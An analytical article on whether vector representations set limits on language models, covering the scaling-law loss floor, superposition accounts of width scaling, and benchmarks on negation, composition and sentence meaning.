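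*E* makes up 88% of the predicted loss at Chinchilla's size, so someone who thinks vectors cannot hold meaning might argue that *E* reflects the meaning vectors miss.

### What the constant contains

Hoffmann and colleagues derived their formula by comparing a trained model with a perfect predictor, which assigns every possible next token its true probability, and with the best transformer that *N* parameters allow. The trained model's loss is the perfect predictor's loss, plus the gap between the perfect predictor and the best transformer, plus the gap between the best transformer and the trained one. They took *E* to be the perfect predictor's loss and wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", which is the surprise that remains for a reader who makes the best possible use of the preceding words.

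The loss of any model exactly equals the entropy of the next token plus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026). The card with "London" or "France" on it shows how vectors could add to the divergence. The true probabilities are 50% each, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. If a model's vectors force it to give "Paris" and "UK" the same probability as the right words, it will assign 25% to each of the four, and its loss will be 1.39 nats. The vectors cause all of the extra 0.69 nats.

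If a wider model can separate the four words, this error shrinks as *N* grows and belongs in the size term. But if no transformer of any size could separate them, the error would stay the same in every training run, and the fitting procedure would count it as part of *E*. Reading *E* as the entropy of text therefore assumes that the gap between the best transformer and the perfect predictor shrinks to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues supported this with a theorem about networks of two layers, whose gap should shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. They had no such theorem for transformers. The fitted constant is really

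*E* = *H* + *c* + *e*,

where *H* is the true unpredictability of the text, *c* is any error that the architecture can never remove, and *e* is the error that comes from choosing the wrong formula or fitting it badly. Critics need *c* to be greater than zero. A scaling law only gives the sum.

*H* also depends on how much text the model can see, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) used well-trained models to estimate the lowest possible loss at different context lengths. On several text datasets, their estimates followed *C*₀ + *C*/*l*^γ, where *l* is the number of visible tokens and the other symbols are constants, so each extra token lowers the loss by less than the one before. A scaling law fitted to models with the same context length can therefore estimate the floor only for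 that length.

*H* also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) estimated the loss that existing models would reach with unlimited context. For the open model OLMo, this loss was 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. (A bit is 0.69 nats, and counting by character removes differences in how models split words into tokens.) On one large collection of web pages, the estimates for four families of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. Because the text was the same, part of each limit must come from the model.

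That part need not be permanent, since the four families also differ in size and training data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) compared several classes of model at increasing amounts of training text. It found that their curves of loss against context length converged on a single curve, and concluded that this curve is a property of the text. The result makes it unlikely that any one class has a large error of its own, but it cannot rule out an error that all the classes share, which is what critics of vectors claim.

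A permanent error could also matter even if it is too small to notice in the average loss. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a step of reasoning that vectors cannot represent, and that a model's loss on those tokens is one nat higher than a perfect predictor's. This would add only 0.01 to *E*, which is less than the standard error of 0.03 in Epoch AI's estimate of *E*.

### One set of experiments, two floors

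Besiroglu and colleagues set out to check the Chinchilla formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their data, so the Epoch AI team took it from a chart, reading the size, computation and loss of 240 training runs from the position and colour of each dot. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

| | Original fit | Epoch AI refit |
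|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term, 70 billion parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Text term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The difference came mainly from a mistake in the original fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. They later confirmed this. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the paper's two other methods also pointed to about 20. The refit gives 20 as well, which is a good reason to prefer it.

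The size term hardly changed, but the text term fell by almost half and the constant rose. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.81 for a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times the text. Under the refit, no model of any size could reach that loss, because the floor is 1.82. Anyone arguing from the height of the floor would therefore have to change their conclusion after the software was corrected.

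Better software solves only part of the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions for models trained with 300 times as much computation as the largest run. Depending on the set of runs, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 about the computation needed to reach the same loss. In a set of artificial runs, two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible disagreed by a factor of 75.

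All of these fits use the same formula, but there are others. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan and colleagues' way of linking size and text. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting larger models from smaller ones was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two had about the same error in the most distant predictions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) recommend replacing such formulas with a small neural network trained on the measured runs, which predicted the loss more accurately in their tests. They also warn that leaving out the constant can reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value. This probably explains part of the difference between Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and the later 0.34.

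The estimated floor also depends heavily on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Farseer formula gave a floor close to zero, while the Chinchilla formula gave a much higher one. The paper favors the lower floor because almost every long passage in the training data occurs only once, and so has only one recorded continuation. This argument is weak, because the author of such a passage could have continued it differently.

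A more modest approach is to compare the best existing model with the estimated floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, with 512 bytes of context. The best open model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which is 7% higher. Because a vector-based model has already reached 0.638, the true unpredictability of text and any permanent error can add up to at most that much, and each better model lowers this limit.

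### An experiment that could separate the parts

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in human writing, so nobody can subtract *H* from *E*. Researchers could instead train models on artificial text whose probabilities are known. They could then fit a scaling law, compare its constant with the true entropy, and look for a gap that persists as the models get wider.

Barkeshli and colleagues built data of this kind. They created a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and trained small transformers to predict the path of a walker that moves to a random neighbour at each step. Each point has 13 neighbours on average, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of about 2.6 nats. They also trained transformers on text generated by very simple language models, ranging from one that looks only at the previous word to a four-layer transformer.

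The aim was to explain the exponents rather than to break *E* into parts. The loss on random walks followed a power law about as closely as the loss on ordinary language does. A random walk has no meaning to learn, so the shape of a loss curve can't show whether a model is learning meaning.

Even a full comparison with the known entropy would not settle the question if a small transformer generated the text, because a transformer can, by construction, represent everything in it. A fair test of the critics' claim would need text with known probabilities and the kind of structure they think vectors cannot hold, such as text generated by a formal grammar with deep nesting or by a program that draws logical conclusions. Zucchet and colleagues studied ambiguity using artificial text with known probabilities, but each word depended only on the previous two.

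### Why the loss falls as vectors get longer

The size term is easier to connect to vectors than *E* is. Liu and colleagues measured open language models and showed that they store far more features than they have dimensions, and they explain why this should produce a power law.

Their toy model receives a list of 10,240 numbers, one for each feature. On average one feature is active (nonzero) at a time, with a random strength between 0 and 2, and some features are active much more often than others. The model compresses this list into a vector of *m* numbers, with *m* between 8 and 1,024, and then rebuilds the list. It learns a vector for each feature and compresses the list by adding up the vectors of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To rebuild a feature, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's vector, adds a constant and replaces any negative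 result with zero. The loss is the squared difference between the rebuilt list and the original.

Liu and colleagues used weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks parameters a little at every step, to control how the model uses its space. With weight decay on, the vectors of rare features shrink to nothing, and the model represents only about *m* features, which barely overlap. They call this weak superposition. When they reversed the setting, so that it pushed every vector towards a length of 1, the model represented all 10,240 features with overlapping vectors, which they call strong superposition.

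Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model doesn't represent. It equals their total frequency times 4/3, the average squared strength of an active feature. How fast the loss falls as the width *m* grows depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^1.2, the loss falls as 1/*m*^0.2, and halving it takes 32 times the width. With other distributions, the loss may not follow a power law.

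Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature vectors. If only feature *j* is active, with a strength of 1, the model reconstructs any other feature *i* as the dot product of their two vectors instead of zero, which adds the square of that dot product to the loss. Vectors packed into *m* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*m*, as the bound on overlaps implies, so the square is about 1/*m*. Doubling *m* therefore halves every pair's contribution, and so the loss, regardless of which features are common. Liu and colleagues tried three very different patterns of frequency and found that the loss fell as *m* to the power of −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89. But the loss falls faster when a few features are far more common than the rest.

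To test this on real models, they treated each token as a feature, since a language model scores tokens by taking dot products with their vectors. They measured the loss of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. They then fitted

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + constant,

with the same *C* and *a* for all models but a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The best value of *a* was 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. This is close to the predicted 1, though 16 free constants give the formula a good deal of room. The constants differed between families on the same text, so they can't be pure measures of the text's unpredictability.

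A second check uses the Chinchilla models. Developers who widen a model usually add layers too, and in these models the number of parameters *N* grew with width as *m*^2.52. In Epoch AI's refit, the loss falls as *N*^−0.35, which is equivalent to *m*^−0.88 and agrees well with the other estimate.

Neither check separates the effect of width from that of depth. The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly 12 times the number of layers times *m*², so an exponent of 2.52 means that a model twice as wide also has about 1.4 times as many layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different shapes with about 1.5 billion parameters each. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. At this size, the Chinchilla formula puts the size term at about 0.3 nats. If width alone determined that term, the wider model's loss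 should have been lower by more than half of it, around 0.18 nats, but the two losses differed by at most about 0.07 nats. The wider model had an eighth as many layers, which probably cancelled out much of the gain from its width.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored depth. They suggest that part of the loss comes from representing words and part from processing them, and that the two parts stay roughly balanced in well-designed models. They also suggest that processing matters more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers. They think developers could keep widening their models, but that this no longer lowers the loss efficiently.

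### A floor that more text cannot remove

The toy model's law rests partly on geometry and partly on observation, and Liu and colleagues did not solve the model exactly. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. A bigram model predicts the next word from the current word alone. The ideal version is a table with a row for each word, listing how often each possible next word follows it. Their model compresses this table by giving each word a fixed random vector of *m* numbers and learning only how to turn these vectors into predictions.

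Because the ideal table is known, they could measure the narrow model's regret, which is how much worse it did than the table. Regret excludes the error caused by the unpredictability of the text, which nobody can separate out for a full language model. Part of the regret comes from the narrow vectors and part from limited text. The error from limited text is proportional to the vocabulary size divided by the amount of text, so it is negligible in a collection of web pages with 2.1 billion words and a vocabulary of 50,257. The error from the narrow vectors remains however much text the model sees.

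So at any fixed width there is a floor, and the vectors cause it. Its height depends on how quickly word frequencies fall off. In ordinary text, the frequency of the *i*-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/*i*^α. Enoch and Dohmatob measured α at about 0.94 in two collections. For α equal to 1 and a vocabulary of 50,257, their formula gives the following shares of what the full table could learn but the narrow model cannot:

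| Width | Share left unlearned |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 26% |
| 16,384 | 17% |
| 50,257 | 0% |

The floor disappears once the vectors have as many entries as there are words. Experiments with parts of both collections closely matched the theory.

Width helps less here than in the superposition account. Quadrupling the width from 4,096 to 16,384 halves the error, whereas a 1/*m* law would cut it to a quarter. This is partly because the vectors are random, so the model cannot rearrange them to give common words more room or to put similar words close together. A transformer learns its vectors and has many layers to process them. The bigram model also uses a squared error instead of the usual loss, so its percentages do not carry over to a real model.

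The result most favorable to critics concerns a growing vocabulary. If α is greater than 1, the error falls as a power of the width, whatever the vocabulary size. If α is 1 or less, rare words make up so much of the text that width has to keep pace with the vocabulary. If α is 1 and width grows only as the square root of the vocabulary, about half of what could be learned stays unlearned at every scale. Someone could argue that the number of things worth telling apart grows like this vocabulary, and that developers can never widen their models fast enough.

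This would only work, though, if each new thing needed its own unrelated vector, as each word does in the bigram model. A language model can represent a new thing by combining features it already has, so "a purple bicycle made of glass" needs no direction of its own. The vocabulary of tokens also stays fixed when a developer makes a model wider. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, even sees a mismatch in the other direction. Hidden states vary continuously, but a model must output one of a finite number of tokens, so its vectors can hold distinctions that no single token expresses.

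### What it costs to halve the error

Width therefore limits what a model of any given size can represent, but the limit loosens as the model grows. A wide enough model can bring the error below any chosen level above zero, though no finite width eliminates it. The exponents determine how much the model must grow for each further reduction in error.

If the error falls exactly as 1/*m*, halving it takes twice the width. With the measured exponent of 0.91, it takes 2.14 times the width. Raising these factors to the power of 2.52 converts them to 5.7 and 6.8 times as many parameters. Epoch AI's refit, which doesn't use width, gives 2^(1/0.3478), or 7.3 times. The three estimates agree reasonably well, partly because the Chinchilla models and the open models have similar proportions.

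A developer would normally add text as well, since a larger model trained on the same text soon gains little. In the refit, halving the text term takes 6.7 times as many tokens, so halving both terms takes about 49 times the computation. Chinchilla scaled up this way would have 510 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens. The size term would fall from 0.081 to 0.041 and the text term from 0.075 to 0.038, lowering the loss by 4%.

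Each further halving multiplies the parameters and text required by the same factors but removes half as much error as the one before. Three halvings would bring the size term down to 0.01 nats, but would require 28 trillion parameters and about 410 trillion tokens of text. These figures assume that architecture, data quality and training methods stay as they were in 2022, and improvements in any of them would lower the requirements. This growth explains why someone could look at a scaling law and conclude that progress must stall. The stall would come from the practical limit that James Fodor described, in which money and text run out, and the same formula would apply if the error had nothing to do with meaning.

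## Which tests of meaning improve with scale?

Because the pretraining loss is an average, it can hide a weakness that shows up on only a few words. For example, a single "not" may determine whether a sentence means that a patient took a medicine. To find such weaknesses, researchers test models of different sizes on questions whose most natural-sounding answer is wrong.

### Does size alone help?

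In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants had to supply at least 300 examples per task. The organisers tested the tasks on GPT-3 and on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to exclude any that exploited the quirks of one model family. Eleven of the 99 submissions won the lowest prize, and none met the criteria for the larger ones. Paid workers agreed with the official answers to the winning tasks at least 98% of the time.

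One winning task adds "not" to ordinary questions, so that a wrong option becomes the right one. For example, pushing on a pedal is an example of "force" rather than "speed", so if the question asks what it isn't an example of, the answer is "speed". Another redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, and another asks for a famous quotation with an unusual last word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". A larger model has learned the familiar answer more thoroughly and is more likely to give it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still explains inverse scaling this way.

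In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of right answers on five tasks, where guessing would score about 50. The inference task asks whether a conclusion follows from premises such as "if A then B" and "not B". The betting task asks whether a bet was worth taking, after showing examples in which every good bet happened to win. For the last column, the prompt also contained one solved example with its reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

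| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated questions | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Inference from "not B" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.99 |
| Redefined symbols | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Quotations with a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Judging a bet | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |

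As models grew, scores still fell on four of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose on six. A falling curve is therefore a poor guide to how a larger model will do. But size alone came close to solving only two tasks, the bets and a set of sums with misleading examples, and neither has much to do with the meaning of words. On negated questions, the largest model still did worse than random guessing. The scores of 100 and 0 on the inference task probably mean that each of the two smallest models gave a single answer to nearly every question, and that answer happened to be right for one model and wrong for the other.

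Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain the U-shape by splitting the negation task into two skills, answering the plain question and noticing the "not". In a simplified version of their account, a model answers a fraction *a* of the plain questions correctly and takes account of the "not" in a fraction *n* of the negated ones. With two options per question, its score on the negated questions is

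*na* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*).

A model that always ignores "not" scores 40% on negated questions if it answers 60% of the plain versions correctly, and only 10% if it answers 90% correctly. If it answers 90% of the plain versions correctly and also detects 90% of the negations, it scores 82%. In their measurements, accuracy on plain questions rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from plain ones stayed low up to a certain size and then rose steeply. Inverse scaling on this task therefore shows that larger models have learned more facts but not yet how to use "not". The 100 test questions were drawn from those where larger models did better on the plain version, so the pattern is probably less clear in a random sample.

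### Tests that took written reasoning or further training

Zhang and colleagues tested four families of models with three kinds of prompt. Larger models did worse in three of the families when the prompt contained only the question, but better in all four when it also included solved examples with their reasoning. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further began to handle "not" at a smaller size than the original GPT-3 models.

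Wei and colleagues gave PaLM models of different sizes the same solved example with and without its reasoning. On negated questions, the reasoning did not help at 8 billion parameters, where the scores were 52.7% with it and 54.7% without. At 540 billion, it raised the score from 61.7% to 89.0%. Written reasoning did not replace scale on this task, because only the larger models could use it. On the inference task, by contrast, written reasoning gave nearly perfect scores at every size, including 99.6% at 1 billion.

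By 2025 the best chatbots could draw many such inferences without being shown a solved example. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with sentences such as "birds fly", which allow exceptions. Models that scored above 90% overall mostly handled negation well and had no trouble with arguments that had more premises. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring at or below chance on three of the argument patterns that involve negation. Weaker models did well on some patterns with negation and badly on others.

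Other tests concern what a speaker implies. Someone who asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves" will understand the answer as no. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether models could turn such replies into yes or no. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who ran the experiments with infants mentioned earlier, wrote in 2022 that the best model scored 80.6% and that size made almost no difference for most models. He suggested that a ceiling of about 80% on even one important task "might spell game over for scaling". But people scored only about 86% in Ruis and colleagues' comparison, so the gap was small. In their published paper, they attribute the differences between models mainly to how developers trained them after pretraining. Most models did little better than guessing, those trained on many individual instructions did much better, and GPT-4 roughly matched people when it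 wrote out its reasoning first.

Larger GPT-3 models knew more facts than smaller ones but were no better at combining them. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues asked questions that join two facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. When a GPT-3 model answered both component questions correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This share, the compositionality gap, did not shrink as the models grew. It narrowed when the model first wrote down the intermediate question and its answer.

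The limit on successive steps described earlier may explain the gap. A model that answers immediately has to find the year in its earlier layers, so it has only the remaining layers to look up the winner. If it writes "1994" first, it can use all its layers for the second lookup. On this reading, the gap comes from the number of steps, not from a limit on what vectors can represent. Chatbots now often write such steps before they answer, so the gap matters most when a model has to answer immediately.

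### Tests that models still fail

Language models in 2026 still have trouble with negation, even in plainly worded questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 examples, each pairing a question with negated versions of it, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. The three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, repeated the answer in 61%, 53% and 37% of cases. Size helped within this family, but it does not explain the differences between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is its developer's strongest model, repeated the answer in 52% and 40% of cases, both worse than the largest Gemma.

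Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some of the errors may come from models treating the "not" as a slip. But Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident models were of an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it despite the "not", although someone who is sure that the capital is Madrid should find it easier to avoid saying so. They also looked inside four of the open models and found that the "not" weakens the signal for "Madrid" and strengthens a likely alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the signal for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model still answers "Madrid".

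*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account. The study tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, each pairing a plain prompt such as "An animal that can fly is a" with its negation. Models often answered "bird" to both. Given two words to choose from, they chose the right one for 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference towards the right word, though often not far enough to change its answer.

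To find out why, Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers, letting each position draw only on itself and the first token. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. So the later layers were replacing a better answer with words that often occur near the question's words, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to pretraining. They chose the best layer for each model after seeing the scores, which slightly inflates the result. In two of the models, they also found that the middle layers build a vector for the negated phrase as a whole, so that "not gas" promotes words such as "liquid" and "solid". Yoon and colleagues emphasize suppression instead. The two teams used different questions, and models may well do both.

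Small changes of wording also affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on questions with the same content, depending on whether they express negation with the word "not" or with a prefix. A model that applied one general rule for negation probably would not behave this way.

A transformer can keep track of who did what to whom while it reads, as the work on binding shows, but many applications need one vector for a whole sentence. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025) tested how well such vectors match people's sense of similarity. James Fodor, whose 2023 essay predicted limits for language models, and his team wrote 2,800 pairs of sentences and collected about 20 ratings for each. About 1,100 of the pairs are ordinary, and the rest separate wording from meaning.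 Some swap roles, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". Others keep the core event but add details, so that the sentences share fewer words.

They compared three approaches. Transformers turn each sentence into a vector, while semantic parsers turn it into a diagram of who did what, when and where. The team's hybrids use a parser to find the roles, average the word vectors within each role, and compare the sentences role by role. The scores are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

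| Method | Ordinary pairs | Pairs that separate wording from meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| Parser diagrams, compared directly (SMATCH) | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| SentBERT, a transformer | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's embeddings | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| DefSent, a transformer | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid with semantic roles | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On ordinary pairs, averaging the word vectors, which ignores word order, does nearly as well as the best transformer, so these pairs are a weak test of whether a model captures structure. On the difficult pairs, most transformers do badly and the hybrid does best. Combining roles with word vectors helped, whereas comparing parser diagrams directly was no better than using a transformer. The hybrid had two advantages, because the sentences follow a simple template that suits its eight roles and the team corrected the parser's mistakes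 by hand. On all 2,800 pairs together, DefSent scored slightly higher than the hybrid, 0.70 to 0.67. DefSent's developers had trained it to match words with their dictionary definitions, and Fodor and colleagues suspect that this helped, though they are not sure why.

Fodor and colleagues did not vary model size systematically. Scores for newer and larger transformers tended to fall less on the difficult pairs, and they limit their conclusion to models of the scale they tested. The training data made a large difference. SentBERT's score rose to about 0.8 after training on a mixture of all pair types, but only to 0.4 after training on the ordinary pairs alone. Its vectors could therefore represent the distinction, but SentBERT did not learn it from data that rarely required it. Similarly, the models tested on LIMIT did not learn to find new combinations of documents.

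Whether this is a failure is also debatable. A search engine should probably place the two sentences about the professor and the student close together, since they are about the same people and the same kind of event. The human raters agreed closely with one another, but the developers of these models may have wanted a different sort of similarity.

### How many dimensions does meaning take up?

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) directly compared a model's token vectors with a survey in which people rated 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and foolish to wise. To find the kind–cruel direction, they took ten pairs of opposites similar in meaning to kind and cruel, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. The cosine between a word's vector and this direction gives the word's position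 on the scale in that model.

In Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Correlations were similar but somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The match is good for vectors not trained on ratings, but these results are no reason to expect an exact match as models grow.

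The 28 scales are far from independent. Three combined dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the models' placements, whereas any three of 28 unrelated scales would account for about 11%. These dimensions resemble the three that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s, which run from good to bad, strong to weak and active to passive. So the overlap between feature directions comes partly from real connections between ideas, not only from squeezing in too many features. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the shared variation between directions, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. Overlap also has a drawback, because moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call winter kind as well.

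These scales measure only what words suggest, which is part of what they mean. "Wolf" and "shark" may get similar ratings for strength and cruelty even though they name different animals. Mabrok measured something broader, the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is the number of directions in which they vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is crumpled up in three-dimensional space.

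One way to estimate the number of dimensions uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than the nearest. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, the average of ln μ is 1/*k* in a space of *k* dimensions. On a flat sheet, which has two dimensions, the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 65% farther away. An average of 0.05, or about 5% farther away, corresponds to 20 dimensions.

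Mabrok estimated the number of dimensions in which hidden states vary locally, using six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In every model, the estimate rose to a peak of 19 to 22 dimensions in the middle layers and then fell. A different estimator put the final layer at 11 to 17. The peak hardly grew with model size. It was 19.2 in GPT-2, which has 768 entries per vector, and 20.2 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600. The hidden states vary locally in only 1% to 3% of the available dimensions.

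The flat trend in estimated dimension does not show that wider vectors add nothing to meaning, because the estimate does not count the ideas a model can represent. Suppose each hidden state contains 20 features from a stock of 50,000, each with its own strength. States close to any given one then differ in about 20 ways, however large the stock is. This fits the finding that the number of dimensions a vector needs depends mainly on how many things it holds at once. The estimates may also be too low, because they rest on about 1,800 hidden states per layer, and such methods tend to underestimate dimension when the points are sparse and the true dimension is high. All six models are small by the standards of 2026, so the flat trend may not continue in larger ones.

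Mabrok also measured the highest-scoring next token's lead over the runner-up. The median lead grew with model size, from about 0.5 to about 0.6, but in the closest 5% of cases the lead stayed below about 0.04 to 0.06 in every model. Mabrok attributes these close cases to ambiguity in the language itself. That is plausible, but this measurement, like the constant in a scaling law, cannot rule out a limit shared by all six models.

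### Do good scores overstate understanding?

James Fodor argued in 2025 that rising scores are poor evidence of general ability, because developers build their models with the tests in mind. GPT-4 answered 65% of physics questions correctly when the questions were public, but only 26% when the testers generated new ones. Even when a model hasn't seen the questions, he argues, it may be able to do a task without the insight a person would need. One team trained the language model BERT on logic puzzles, and it got nearly perfect scores on new puzzles produced in the same way. When the team produced the same kind of puzzle by a slightly different method, the scores fell, close to chance on the harder ones, because BERT had learned statistical quirks of the original method.

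Fodor's other main evidence is that small changes to a question lower models' scores. Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems lowered scores by 1 to 9 percentage points, and adding a sentence that only seemed relevant lowered them by up to 65. GPT-4's score on one logic task dropped from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. Fodor concludes that the models learn surface regularities but not the structure of the problems.

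But a model may also fail such questions because of habits learned in training, even if its vectors hold the right structure. Zhou and colleagues found this with negation, where switching off some late layers improved the answers. Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems may mislead models for a similar reason, since the sentences in textbook problems are usually needed for the solution. Training can also change these habits. When irrelevant sentences were added, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step, fell by 17 points, while other models' scores fell by up to 65.

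This is a stronger defence of the vectors than of the models. A doctor who gets the wrong answer about a patient's medicine isn't helped by the model's middle layers having represented the "not". The defence is also incomplete, because the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong after Zhou and colleagues' intervention, and nobody has shown that they had represented those prompts correctly.

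Fodor doubts that written reasoning solves the problem, because the steps may not be what produces the answer. When researchers put a mistake near the start of a model's reasoning, it gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time on seven of eight tasks, and larger models' answers depended on the steps less often than smaller models' did. In another experiment, a model trained to write out its arithmetic scored 95%, and 94% with meaningless filler in place of the steps. But whether the steps matter depends on the task, and written reasoning clearly helped the largest PaLM model with negated questions. It probably matters most when a model cannot reach the answer in one pass, such as when it must combine two facts it learned separately.

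## Does lower prediction loss bring better reasoning?

On many of these tests, writing out their reasoning or receiving further training changed models' scores more than size did. Scaling laws cover neither effect because they predict only pretraining loss. Concluding that a larger model will or won't reason better also requires evidence of how loss relates to reasoning ability.

### Two scaling hypotheses

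In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen distinguished two versions of the optimistic view. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. According to the weak scaling hypothesis, researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and they need a great deal of computation both to search for the pieces and to run them, since the pieces are large. A critic who thinks that predicting text will never produce reasoning has to reject the strong hypothesis but can accept the weak one.

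The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI scaling myths*, that scaling laws only describe how well a model predicts the next word. Users care instead about which new abilities a model has, they wrote, and no law governs that. They acknowledged that larger models had gained new abilities so far, but saw no guarantee that this would continue.

A small drop in average loss can accompany a large improvement in multi-step reasoning. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps, each one token long. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.9, its loss on those tokens is 0.105 nats per token, and it completes the calculation without a mistake 12% of the time. At 0.95, the loss is 0.051 and it succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.99, the loss is 0.010 and it succeeds 82% of the time. If such tokens make up 1% of the test text, the improvement from 0.9 to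 0.99 lowers the average loss by only about 0.001 nats per token.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that forecasting the loss is not the same as forecasting any particular ability. It also means that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Pachocki thinks the link is strong enough to base safety policy on. In November 2026 he proposed that AI developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross one until they can monitor and understand their models well enough. To support the proposal, he published the figures that METR analysed, which give the loss of 13 OpenAI models on company code.

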